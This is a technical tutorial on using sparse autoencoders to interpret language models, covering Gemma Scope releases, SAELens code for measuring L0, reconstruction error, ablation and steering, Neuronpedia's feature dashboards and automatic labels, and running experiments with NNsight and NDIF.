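| Collection | Model | Layers and places | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | Attention, MLP and residual stream at all 26 layers | 16,384 and 65,536 |
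| | | Residual stream at layer 12 | All powers of two from 16,384 to 1,048,576 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | Attention, MLP and residual stream at all 42 layers | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31 | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| | Gemma 2 27B | Residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34 | 131,072 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat versions | Attention, MLP and residual stream at four depths | About 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million |
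| | The same models | The same places at every layer | A smaller choice |

The first Gemma Scope collection has no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so users of that model have to use the base model's SAEs and check how well they fit. Gemma Scope 2 covers the base and chat versions of every model it includes. It also contains transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation, and crosscoders, which read several layers at once. For most work, Google recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 features and the "medium" sparsity setting, which targets 30 to 60 active features per token.

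Chanin has trained Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for Gemma 3 1B. During training, a Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation several times, first with only a small block of its features and then with larger and larger blocks. This pushes general features into the first block. It also reduces feature absorption, where a general feature stays off because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fail to fire on "snake" if another feature responds to snakes. *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* lists the release names, such as `gemma-2-2b-res-matryoshka-dc`. For these releases, the `sae_id` is the TransformerLens hook point.

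For other models, Neuronpedia's list of releases is a good place to look. In autumn 2026 it included SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, Alibaba's own Qwen Scope, the Llama Scope SAEs that Fudan University trained for Llama 3.1 8B, and single releases for OpenAI's gpt-oss and for Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia runs largely on SAELens, but a release listed there may not be in the SAELens registry, so it's worth trying the loading call before planning a project around one.

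### The size of one SAE

The SAE loaded above reads the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It has 2,304 inputs and 16,384 features. Like all Gemma Scope SAEs, it uses JumpReLU, so each feature has a learned threshold.

| Part | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrix `W_enc` | 2,304 × 16,384 | 37,748,736 |
| Decoder matrix `W_dec` | 16,384 × 2,304 | 37,748,736 |
| Encoder constants `b_enc` | 16,384 | 16,384 |
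| Thresholds | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Decoder constants `b_dec` | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Total | | 75,532,544 |

At four bytes per number, one 16k SAE adds 302 MB to the model's 10.5 GB. The 16k SAEs for all 26 layers together take 7.9 GB. The widest SAE for layer 12 has 4.8 billion parameters and takes 19.3 GB, almost twice as much as the model.

The output also takes up memory, because `encode` returns a number for every feature, including the zeros. For a 1,000-token prompt, the output takes 66 MB with 16k features and 4.2 GB with a million. When processing many texts, it is better to keep only the non-zero entries.

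### Reading L0 and the reconstruction error

Three methods do the work. `encode` turns activations into feature values, `decode` turns feature values back into activations, and `forward` does both in turn. All three accept any PyTorch tensor whose last dimension is 2,304, whichever library it came from. The next lines collect the activations with a plain hook:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

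name = "google/gemma-2-2b"
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
prompt = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)(
    "The capital of France is", return_tensors="pt")
layer = model.model.layers[12]
saved = {}

def read(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["h"] = h.detach().clone()

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(read)
with torch.no_grad():
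    model(**prompt)
    handle.remove()
    h = saved["h"][0, 1:]            # leave out the start marker
    f = sae.encode(h)
    error = h - sae.decode(f)

print((f > 0).sum(-1))                           # L0 of each token
print(error.norm(dim=-1) / h.norm(dim=-1))       # relative error
print(f[-1].topk(10))                            # strongest features at "is"
```

L0 is the number of features that are active on a token. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives an average of 80.47 for this SAE, so on a typical token 99.5% of the features are at zero. The code skips the start-of-text marker because models tend to give that position an unusually large activation, which can distort the averages. A low L0 leaves fewer features to look up when someone wants to know what the model represents at "is", but it also makes the reconstruction worse because there are fewer directions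 to add up. Comparing the errors of two SAEs with very different L0s therefore makes little sense.

You can't always spot a mistake from tensor shapes alone. The guide's first example passes random numbers to `encode` to show the shapes, then prints their average L0. That L0 is meaningless because random vectors of this size have a length of about 48, while real activations at this layer have an average length of 149 and a very different structure.

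Neuronpedia lists a mean squared error of 1.54 for the SAE. This is an average over 2,304 coordinates, so a whole error vector has a squared length of about 1.54 × 2,304 = 3,548 and a length of about 60. That is about 40% of the typical activation's length of 149. The same page gives an explained variance of 0.75, so the error is a quarter of the variance, but it is only 16% of the activation's squared length (60² / 149²). The two percentages differ because variance measures only how activations spread around their average, and the SAE can supply that average through its constants without using any feature.

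Users can also check their set-up against these numbers. If L0 is far from 80, or the relative error is far from 0.4, the activations probably come from the wrong place. The Hugging Face option `output_hidden_states` returns a list of the stream at every layer, and a common mistake is to pick the wrong entry. The first entry is the embedding, so the output of layer 12 is entry 13.

A second kind of measure asks how much the model suffers when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Neuronpedia reports the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The loss is 2.94 normally and 3.05 with the SAE in place, so the probability of the correct token falls by about 10%. With the activation removed altogether, it is 12.44. Neuronpedia turns the three numbers into a score:

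```
(12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94) = 0.99
```

The loss increase of 0.11 is more informative than the score of 0.99, because almost any reconstruction would get a high score. The score compares the reconstruction with zeroing the layer. Zeroing a middle layer of this model makes all the token scores equal, as the plain hook did earlier, so the loss is the same as for guessing at random among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens, which is ln(256,000) = 12.45.

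Neither L0 nor the error shows whether the features correspond to anything a person would recognise. Neuronpedia lists one simple test of this, which uses classifiers to identify topics such as a person's profession or the language of a text. A classifier limited to one SAE feature reached 76% accuracy, compared with 65% for one limited to a single coordinate of the raw activation. With all features, accuracy was 96%, and with all coordinates it was 95%. The SAE has therefore concentrated some concepts into single features, but it adds little to what a classifier could already read from the raw activation.

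### Three ways to attach an SAE

The code above only reads features. Changing them during a run requires inserting the SAE into the model, and there are three ways to do this.

**HookedSAETransformer** extends HookedTransformer, TransformerLens's older class. It adds hook points inside the SAE, such as `blocks.12.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post` for the feature values. `run_with_saes` attaches SAEs for one run, and `add_sae` attaches them until a call to `reset_saes`. Models should be loaded with `from_pretrained_no_processing`, because most SAEs were trained on raw activations, which HookedTransformer's default weight processing can change. Gemma's normalisation rules out the centring step of this processing, so the running example should avoid the largest changes, but loading without processing is still safer. Some SAEs were trained on processed activations instead. If an SAE was trained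 with SAELens, the `cfg.json` file in its repository records the options its author used to load the model.

**SAETransformerBridge** does the same for TransformerBridge. Users need it for models that HookedTransformer can't load, such as the larger Gemma 3 models. The SAELens guide marks it as beta on the grounds that TransformerLens 3 is still in beta. TransformerLens 3.0 was released in April 2026, so the label may be out of date, although the developers have also warned that the interface may change. For models that both classes support, they recommend the older HookedSAETransformer as more mature. But HookedSAETransformer is built on HookedTransformer, which the next major version of TransformerLens will remove, so the bridge or no wrapper at all is a better choice for new code that has to last.

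**Plain PyTorch or NNsight** works with any model, because an SAE from SAELens is an ordinary PyTorch module. The user has to find the right layer and handle the error term. `sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name` gives the layer in TransformerLens's old naming, here `blocks.12.hook_resid_post`, and some SAEs also include the Hugging Face name in `hf_hook_name`.

### What the error term does

Researchers often switch a feature off to find out whether the model uses it, a method called feature ablation. The simplest version encodes the activation x, sets one feature to zero, decodes, and puts the result back into the model. The trouble is that the reconstruction was never equal to x in the first place. Write dᵢ for the decoder direction of feature i, fᵢ for its value and e for the error term:

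```
x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec
e  = x − x̂
```

Setting fᵢ to zero removes one term from the sum, so the decoder returns x̂ − fᵢdᵢ. There are two options for what to put back:

```
without the error term:   x̂ − fᵢdᵢ      =  x − fᵢdᵢ − e
with the error term:      x̂ − fᵢdᵢ + e  =  x − fᵢdᵢ
```

With the error term, switching off feature i changes the activation by exactly −fᵢdᵢ. Without it, the activation also loses the whole reconstruction error. In the running example, losing the error moves the activation by about 60, while switching off an average feature moves it by about 6.6. Neuronpedia gives 532 as the average sum of all feature values on a token, which is about 6.6 for each of the 80 active features. Gemma Scope's decoder directions have length 1, so a feature's value is also the distance it moves the activation.

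The toy model from the first section shows how this can mislead. The activation (2, 4) has feature values of 2 for food, 2 for weddings and 0 for law. Its reconstruction is (0.8, 1.6), which leaves an error of (1.2, 2.4).

| Change | Stream | "cake" | "bride" | "court" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 4) | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Food off, with the error term | (0, 4) | 3.9% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Food off, without the error term | (−1.2, 1.6) | 3.6% | 89.4% | 6.9% |
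| Nothing off, without the error term | (0.8, 1.6) | 48.1% | 48.1% | 3.7% |

Switching off the food feature barely affects "court", but comparing only the first and third rows would give the false impression that the feature had been holding it back. The third and fourth rows both lack the error, so their streams differ by exactly the food feature. However, comparing them measures the feature's effect in a model already damaged by the missing error.

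In SAELens, setting `sae.use_error_term = True` before attaching the SAE adds the reconstruction error back to the SAE's output. The library computes this error from the unchanged features. People who write their own version have to do the same, because an error computed after the ablation would cancel the ablation and return the original activation x.

The developers' examples don't always follow this. In the guide's NNsight example, a function encodes the output of layer 12, sets the ten strongest features at every position to zero, and returns `sae.decode(features)`, which then overwrites the layer's output. Checked against the formulas, this is the version without the error term. It subtracts the ten features and also the whole error, at every position including the start marker. The cure is to compute the error before changing any feature and to add it back at the end. This version also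 does without the guide's loop over positions:

```python
def ablate_top_features(hidden_states, sae, k=10):
    features = sae.encode(hidden_states)
    error = hidden_states - sae.decode(features)      # before any change
    strongest = features.topk(k, dim=-1).indices
    kept = features.scatter(-1, strongest, 0.0)
    return sae.decode(kept) + error
```

The guide's example also treats `output[0]` as the activations for the whole batch, which is correct only when the layer returns a tuple. In versions of the Hugging Face library where the layer returns a plain tensor, `output[0]` contains only the first prompt's activations, and the guide's loop fails.

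The guide's ablation example for HookedSAETransformer has the same gap. It switches off feature 1000 without turning on the SAE's error term. Feature 1000 is probably inactive on the example's short prompt, since only about one feature in 200 is active on a given token. If so, switching it off should have no effect, but the output changes anyway.

A quick way to check any ablation code is to switch off a feature that is inactive on the whole prompt. If the model's scores change by more than rounding, the code has left out the error term. On this SAE, leaving it out shifts the predictions by an average of 0.10 in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Many single features probably have a smaller effect.

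### Ablating and steering without the decoder

Since the correct ablation only subtracts fᵢdᵢ, there is no need to decode anything. The next lines continue from the earlier code and work on the Hugging Face model directly:

```python
i = int(f[-1].argmax())              # strongest feature at "is"
d = sae.W_dec[i].detach()            # its decoder direction

def run(change):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
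        h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        new = change(h)
        return (new, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else new
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(hook)
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(**prompt).logits
    handle.remove()
    return logits

normal  = run(lambda h: h)
ablated = run(lambda h: h - sae.encode(h)[..., i:i+1] * d)
steered = run(lambda h: h + 15 * d)
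```

SAELens stores the decoder matrix transposed relative to the usual formula, so a feature's direction is a row of `W_dec`. A column has 16,384 entries, so adding one to the residual stream by mistake raises an error. The subtraction also assumes that the decoder uses the scale of the raw activation, as Gemma Scope's does. If an SAE rescales its inputs at run time, d must be adjusted by the same factor.

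The last line steers with the decoder direction d. Since d has length 1, a strength of 15 adds a vector about a tenth as long as a typical activation at this layer, and 15 is more than twice the average value of an active feature. Both comparisons help in choosing a first strength, and it makes sense to try several values from there.

Steering with a negative strength subtracts the same amount of the feature's direction at every token, whereas ablation removes only the feature's existing contribution and so does nothing where the feature is inactive. A third option, often called clamping, sets the feature to a chosen value c by adding (c − fᵢ)d. This makes the feature's total contribution the same at every token, but it requires running the encoder each time.

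Plain steering uses only one row from the SAE. The row's 2,304 numbers take up 9 kB, and the other 302 MB can be deleted before the model starts generating text. Any tool that can add a vector to a layer can use the row.

The decoder's direction for a feature is better for steering than the encoder's because it is what the feature contributes to the activation. The encoder's direction is tuned to detect the feature and ignore similar ones. On Neuronpedia's chart for this SAE, the cosine similarity between the two directions ranges from about 0.3 to 0.9, where 1 would mean that they point the same way, so they differ considerably for some features.

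The strongest feature at a token can be one that fires on almost everything, so it helps to look up feature i before drawing strong conclusions from ablating it.

### Training an SAE, and the other libraries

SAELens started as a training library. To train an SAE, a user specifies the model, hook point, dataset and SAE type in a configuration and passes it to `LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner`. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* recommends two types. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features across a batch of tokens and is easier to train. JumpReLU may give slightly better results but takes more tuning, and with Google DeepMind's original loss it works best on two billion tokens or more. The developers now class the ReLU, TopK and Gated types as legacy. They say one A100 graphics card can train a decent SAE for a real language model within hours. The tutorial's sample run uses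 123 million tokens on a one-layer model, while Google used four billion for each of its 16k-feature SAEs, so a user's own SAE for Gemma will usually be worse than the published one. The best reasons to train one are to study a model or layer that has no published SAE, or a specialized kind of text.

Two other libraries do similar work but are mainly for training SAEs. EleutherAI's sparsify trains TopK-type SAEs on Hugging Face models and has few options. It computes activations during training instead of storing them on disk, which suits very large models and datasets, but each new setting requires running the language model over the data again. The dictionary_learning library is a research codebase that collects activations through NNsight and is popular for comparing SAE designs. For using existing SAEs, SAELens has the advantage of its registry, and its custom loaders can import SAEs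 trained with either library.

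## Neuronpedia for browsing features

Neuronpedia is a free website with a page for every feature of many published SAEs. Each page, called a dashboard, shows the texts that activate the feature and the output tokens it promotes. A user who has found a strong feature with SAELens can look it up there by its number. In the SAE from the running example, feature 9435 has this path on the site:

`/gemma-2-2b/12-gemmascope-res-16k/9435`

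The path gives the model, the SAE and the feature's number. You need all three to identify a feature, because feature 9435 in an SAE with a different layer or width is an unrelated direction.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It soon became a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, in which players explained neurons and a language model scored their explanations. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations. He had hoped to use them to fine-tune models that explain neurons, but this served only one narrow research question. In early 2024, under the direction of Joseph Bloom, a co-developer of SAELens, Lin closed the game and turned the site into a service for SAE researchers.

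Lin made the code public in March 2025, along with more than 4 TB of data, including over 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. A research group can run a private copy, load its own unpublished SAE, and get the same dashboards, search and steering as on the public site. The group can also replace individual parts, such as the server that runs the models. According to a copy of the project's README, a local copy supports only one such server at a time, so it can test features on only one model at a time. Lin named poor documentation as the biggest risk of the release, so a group planning a private copy may need extra time to set it up.

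### One dashboard, panel by panel

For this SAE, Neuronpedia ran the model on 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens each (4.7 million tokens in total) from the Pile, a large public text collection, and recorded the value of every feature at every token. The table shows four of the SAE's features.

| Feature | Automatic explanation | Some of the most promoted tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9435 | San Francisco and its surroundings | "San" 1.55, "Sanford" 1.01, "Sans" 0.94 | 0.152% |
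| 164 | Wikipedia and its articles | "wiki" 1.36, "wikipedia" 1.30 | 0.230% |
| 16006 | Descriptions of lively cities | "WebServlet" 0.61, "IsContent" 0.61 | 0.251% |
| 28 | Cultural artifacts and social commentary | "creation" 0.58, "pleaſure" 0.57 | 0.319% |

The **top activating texts** panel sorts excerpts by the feature's highest value in each and marks the tokens where the feature is active. Most people read it first, and it easily misleads them. Feature 9435 is active on 0.152% of 4.7 million tokens, or about 7,200, so the twenty strongest examples cover only 0.3% of them. If all twenty mention San Francisco, the feature could still respond more weakly to San Diego, San Antonio and people called Sanford. The site also provides samples from lower ranges of activation, as *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes, and these are better for finding mistakes in a first guess.

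**Promoted and suppressed tokens.** Neuronpedia can compute this panel without any text. It multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with an activation, and lists the ten tokens with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. These scores don't measure how much the feature would change the model's logits, because they leave out the final normalisation and the 13 later layers, all of which respond to whatever the feature adds.

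Neuronpedia lists ten promoted tokens for every feature, even if the feature promotes nothing in particular. The highest of 256,000 scores will stand out even for a random direction. This probably explains why a feature for lively cities promotes "WebServlet", a term from Java programming. A large score doesn't prove that a token is meaningful either. The most suppressed token of feature 9435 is "Roskov", at −1.22, and the next two are "betweenstory" and "propOrder". Some odd tokens appear on several pages. For example, "enterOuterAlt" is among the suppressed tokens of the Wikipedia feature and the promoted tokens of the lively-cities feature. A list is informative when its tokens have something in common, as with "wiki" and "wikipedia".

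**Activation density** is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, however weakly. The average density in this SAE is about 0.5%, since its configuration gives 82 active features per token out of 16,384 (Neuronpedia measured 80). All four features in the table are below that average, probably because a few features that fire almost everywhere raise it. A useful feature can have a density near zero because the Pile may contain few examples of what it responds to, such as a chatbot refusing a request. The excerpts are also only 128 tokens long, while Google trained the SAE on passages of 1,024, so a feature that needs several paragraphs of context can look inactive.

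**Automatic explanation.** A language model, here GPT-4o-mini, writes the label under "Explanations", and Neuronpedia names the labelling method beneath it. The labels for all four features come from the older method, which shows the model only texts and activations. GPT-4o-mini was therefore not shown that feature 9435 promotes "Sanford", "Sans" and "Sanctions". A label can also be so vague that no text would contradict it. "Cultural artifacts and social commentary", for example, could describe almost any article or novel.

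**Live test.** The user types a text, the site runs the model and the SAE on it, and the page shows the feature's value at each token. This is the only panel that lets a reader test a guess on texts chosen to prove it wrong. For feature 9435, there are at least two guesses worth separating:

| Text | If the feature stands for the city | If it responds to the word "San" |
|---|---|---|
| We moved to San Francisco. | active | active |
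| We moved to San Diego. | off | active |
| We drove over the Golden Gate Bridge. | active | off |

The promoted tokens can't settle this because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. A feature that merely keeps part of the word "San" from the input would therefore promote "San" too. Most people would try the first text in the table, but it is the only one that provides no evidence either way. Trying each word in several sentences also helps, since a feature can stay inactive without enough context.

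### How a language model writes and scores a label

The older method, which OpenAI developed for neurons, gives the labelling model a list of tokens and activations from the top texts and asks for a summary. One of the methods Lin introduced in 2025, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, instead shows the labelling model the token with the highest activation, 24 tokens of text around it, and the ten tokens the feature most promotes. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that this method produces shorter labels and is better at recognising features that promote a particular next token. Such features are hard to label from input texts alone, because the word they promote comes after the token on which they fire.

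Labels from different methods and models often disagree. Neuronpedia has three labels for one feature at layer 16. GPT-4o-mini's label mentions maximum and minimum values in data, Gemini 2.0 Flash's is the token "max", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's is "maximum limits and properties". Only the first implies that the feature fires on "minimum", which a live test could check within seconds. Another feature, at layer 20, promotes "dog", "dogs" and "canine". Its five labels range from dog behaviour in general to "dog walking accessories", and someone who saw only the last one would think the feature was much narrower than it is.

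Neuronpedia publishes most labels without anyone checking them. One consists of the labelling model's working notes, which discuss at length the instruction to use 3 to 20 words. Users can vote on a label, write their own, or have a newer model generate one.

Some labels have a score of up to 100. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes a scoring method that also relies on a language model. In OpenAI's version, a second model is given the label and a text, but not the activations, and predicts the feature's value at each token. The more closely its predictions follow the real values, the higher the score. A test called detection uses less compute because the second model doesn't make a prediction for every token. It is given the label and a mix of texts, and only identifies which texts activate the feature.

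The choice of texts greatly affects the score. Suppose that feature 9435 responds to "San" in any place name, and that the judge gets ten texts, five of which activate it. If those five are the strongest examples and all mention San Francisco, the label "San Francisco" scores ten out of ten. If they come from the whole range of activation strengths and two of them mention San Diego and San Antonio instead, the judge rejects those two, and the same label scores eight.

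The research group EleutherAI studied such labels at scale. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes the set-up, in which a pipeline labelled features from SAEs of several sizes and types, trained on two open-weight models, and scored the labels with five new methods. One of them changes a feature's value and asks whether a label can account for the effect on the output. This method could explain features that the input-based scores had missed. In its summary of the findings, EleutherAI reports that open models wrote and judged labels reasonably well but somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the models' labels resembled those that people wrote. The costs differed much more than the quality:

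| Way of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features | Total cost | At the same rate, one 16k SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | about $200,000 | about $2,200 |
| New pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | $93 |
| New pipeline with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | $14 |

Neuronpedia's game gave a similar result on quality. Half of the players' explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, according to Lin, so GPT-4 did about as well as the volunteers. But matching volunteers is weak evidence of quality if they also judged neurons by their strongest examples, and a language model did the scoring. Neither comparison measures the share of labels that are correct across a feature's whole range. Both also used models that are now old, although many of the labels on the site are from the same period. For example, the label "references to pets and related topics" on a layer 7 feature comes from GPT-4o-mini, and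 Neuronpedia marks it "No Scores". A label like this is good enough for finding a feature but not for drawing conclusions about the model.

### The work of checking by hand

If labels are unreliable, somebody has to read the texts. Li and colleagues object that existing dashboards leave users to go through huge numbers of text fragments without a system. For example, someone looking for a concept across all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with ten candidate features per layer and twenty fragments per feature, would have to read 5,200 fragments. At five seconds each, that would take more than seven hours.

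Li and colleagues' own tool, ConceptViz, reduces the number of features a user has to read. The user enters a concept, and the tool shows how well the SAE at each layer matches it, which helps the user choose a layer. It then maps the features, placing related ones close together, and highlights those near the query. The user can test the few that remain on their own input and use them to steer the model, all in one window. The tool also helps the user word the query, since a word such as "interest" could mean a bank rate, a hobby or attention. Li and colleagues report that it made the work easier in two worked scenarios and a user study.

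ConceptViz takes its texts and labels from Neuronpedia, however, so it inherits the labels' mistakes. A feature with a wrong label can end up far from the query, and the user will never open it. Hussein and colleagues' map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features gives a quick impression of the whole SAE, including the surprisingly large share of features for programming. But it can mislead in the same way, because a language model named both the features and the clusters.

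In May 2026 Neuronpedia added a natural language autoencoder, developed with Anthropic, that turns an activation directly into an English description without using features. This saves the user from reading dozens of feature pages for one token. The description still needs checking, because it too is written by a language model about numbers the reader can't interpret.

### Finding a feature

There are three ways to search, and they fail in different ways.

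When you search by meaning, the site compares the query with the text of the labels. A search for "San Francisco" should find feature 9435, but a search for "San Diego" may not, even if the feature responds to San Diego, because the label doesn't mention it.

Neuronpedia can run a model on a sentence and return the features with the highest activations. This doesn't depend on labels, so it's better than label search for finding which features are active on a given input. By default, the site sorts features by their highest activation on any token, so a feature that is strong on almost every text can rank first.

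In April 2025, Neuronpedia announced that users could also list the strongest features at each token. In "The capital of France is", this separates the features at "France" from those at "is", where the model predicts the next token.

Searching by label is fastest when the user has a concept in mind but no text. It is still a good idea to search by running text afterward. If a feature labeled "San Francisco" isn't among the results for a sentence about San Francisco, the label is probably wrong or another feature represents the city.

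Neuronpedia saves the results of these searches and of steering runs, so a page that takes about ten seconds to load the first time loads immediately the next. Other users can see the results only if they have the link, but confidential text is still safer in a private copy of Neuronpedia.

### Steering and the API

On the steering page, a user picks one or more features, sets the strength, and chats with the changed model. The page supports chat and reasoning models, and also accepts vectors from other sources. Users can set the temperature, which controls how random the text is, and the seed, the number that starts the random choices. If both stay the same while the strength changes, any difference in the text comes from the steering. A feature with a convincing label may still steer poorly, so trying it here is a quick way to rule out a bad candidate before writing any code.

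Nearly everything on the site is also available to programs. Putting `/api/feature` in front of a feature's path returns its data as JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read:

`/api/feature/gemma-2-2b/12-gemmascope-res-16k/9435`

Requesting features one at a time is the simplest way to get a few labels into a notebook, but getting all 16,384 would take 16,384 requests to a small organisation's server. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers complete downloads instead. There is also a Python library that can upload a steering vector and generate text with it. Uploading requires a free account and a key.

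### Circuit graphs

A dashboard shows one feature across many texts, whereas a circuit graph shows many features on one prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a path might run from the token "Dallas" through a feature for Texas to the answer "Austin". Each node is an input token, a feature active at one position, a possible output token, or an error term. Each edge measures how much one node directly increased or decreased another. The features come from transcoders, which replace the MLPs and make these contributions easy to calculate. The method keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, so a standard graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last token but not why attention moved it. A version by Fudan University's OpenMOSS team, on Neuronpedia since spring 2026, covers attention too. Michael Hanna and Mateusz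 Piotrowski wrote the original library as Anthropic Fellows, and Lin's organisation, Decode, built the web page for it. According to Neuronpedia, the library has worked with any Hugging Face model that has transcoders since January 2026. A graph is a hypothesis about a simplified copy of the model, and users can test it by changing the relevant features and checking whether the real model's answer changes.

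### Dashboards for your own SAE

Someone who has trained an SAE can make similar pages without the website. Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024) is a Python package that grew out of Callum McDougall's SAEVis, itself a copy of the dashboards in Anthropic's research. It takes an SAE, a model and a set of tokenized texts, and writes an HTML file that opens in any browser. The following lines assume that `sae`, `model` and `tokens` already exist, with the model loaded through HookedTransformer:

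```python
import sae_dashboard.data_writing_fns as writing
from sae_dashboard.sae_vis_runner import SaeVisRunner
from sae_dashboard.sae_vis_data import SaeVisConfig

settings = SaeVisConfig(
    device="cuda",
    dtype="bfloat16",
    minibatch_size_tokens=256,
    minibatch_size_features=64,
    features=list(range(256)),
    hook_point=sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name)

result = SaeVisRunner(settings).run(
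    model=model, encoder=sae, tokens=tokens)
writing.save_feature_centric_vis(
    filename="feature_dashboard.html", sae_vis_data=result)
```

The example on the package's own page dates from before SAELens 6, so its loading call and its `sae.cfg.hook_name` both need changing.

`features` selects the first 256 features, a sensible limit for a first try. The two batch sizes set how much the program processes at once, and lowering them helps if the graphics card runs out of memory. The number of texts affects the result more. With 1,000 excerpts of 128 tokens, a feature with a density of 0.001% will be active on about one token, which is too few to interpret it. With Neuronpedia's 36,864 excerpts, it would be active on about 47.

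The package makes the dashboards but doesn't generate automatic explanations or run live tests on a server. Users who want those features need a private copy of Neuronpedia or a place on the public site. The package also includes a program that writes data in Neuronpedia's format, but according to its documentation, this is mainly for Decode's internal use.

### Coverage, money and the risk of losing access

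Neuronpedia had data for 11 models when Lin released the code. By November 2026, it listed 43, from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Not every tool works with every model. DeepSeek V4 Flash has no SAE release, for example, so a user who wants dashboards should check the list of releases as well as the list of models. That November, the site also returned to its original focus on neurons, with pages for 8.6 million MLP neurons and 1.3 million explanations from the community. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also mentions more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models.

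Neuronpedia is free to use and depends on donations. Its listed supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund. In an early funding request on Manifund, Lin asked for $250,000 for one year, including $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. At the time, the site hosted only GPT-2 Small, which can more or less run without a graphics card. Running the dozens of larger models it now hosts presumably costs far more.

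Hosted tools can shut down even when a company backs them, as happened at the interpretability company Goodfire. In November 2024 its chief executive, Eric Ho, invited developers to build products on its hosted steering service. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* suggested customer-service agents with a brand's own voice and sliders that let users adjust a chatbot's style. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to the top of the same post saying that it had deprecated both the SAE demo and the API. Developers whose products depended on them had to find a replacement, and experiments that used them are now hard to repeat.

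Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B is still on Neuronpedia because the company published the weights. Neuronpedia's servers could also disappear, but its code and data have an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse them, so others could restore the site. Labels can change even while the site is running, whenever someone generates a new one. For repeatable work, it is safest to download the SAE's data at the start and record the labelling method and model with each label.

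## NNsight and NDIF for models too large to host

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights alone take up 810 GB, compared with 5.2 GB for Gemma 2 2B. A large graphics card has 80 GB of memory, so the weights need at least eleven cards, not counting the memory for activations. Most servers hold eight cards, so running the model requires two servers and software that splits it between them.

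NNsight is a Python library that lets you write an experiment once and run it either on your own machine or on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NDIF is a free service, funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), that keeps large open-weight models loaded and runs NNsight experiments on them. David Bau's team at Northeastern University in Boston develops both. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) estimates that models beyond about 100 billion parameters are out of reach for most academics.

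Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, tried to measure how far interpretability research lags behind released models. They started from the 411 works cited in Ferrando and colleagues' survey of interpretability and kept the 184 that ran experiments on open-weight transformers. For each, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. The gap in size also grew, with the median released model going from 2.7 times the size of the median studied model in 2019–2020 to 10.3 times in 2024.

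The gap is easier to establish than its cause. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and hardware are part of the cause, which is plausible. But someone testing a new method may also choose GPT-2 because it runs in seconds and many others have studied it, and free access to a huge model wouldn't change that.

### What happens inside a trace

An NNsight experiment is a block of Python called a trace. This one reads the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It uses the `TransformersModel` class from *nnsight* 0.8.4 (NDIF package page, November 2026). Older tutorials use `LanguageModel` instead.

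```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("google/gemma-2-2b", dispatch=True)
layers = model.model.layers

with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
    h = layers[12].output.save()
    logits = model.output.logits.save()

print(h.shape)      # torch.Size([1, 6, 2304])
```

The class wraps the original Hugging Face model and its tokenizer, and `dispatch=True` loads the weights straight away. The block reads as if the model had already run, but when Python reaches the `with` line, the model hasn't started. NDIF's *llms.md*, a guide for AI coding assistants, describes what happens next:

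1. NNsight takes the text of the block, compiles it and skips the normal execution.
2. It starts the compiled code in a separate thread, a second line of execution within the same program, and runs the model on the prompt.
3. The user's code runs until it asks for `layers[12].output`, then waits.
4. When the model finishes layer 12, a PyTorch hook hands the output to the waiting code, and now the model waits.
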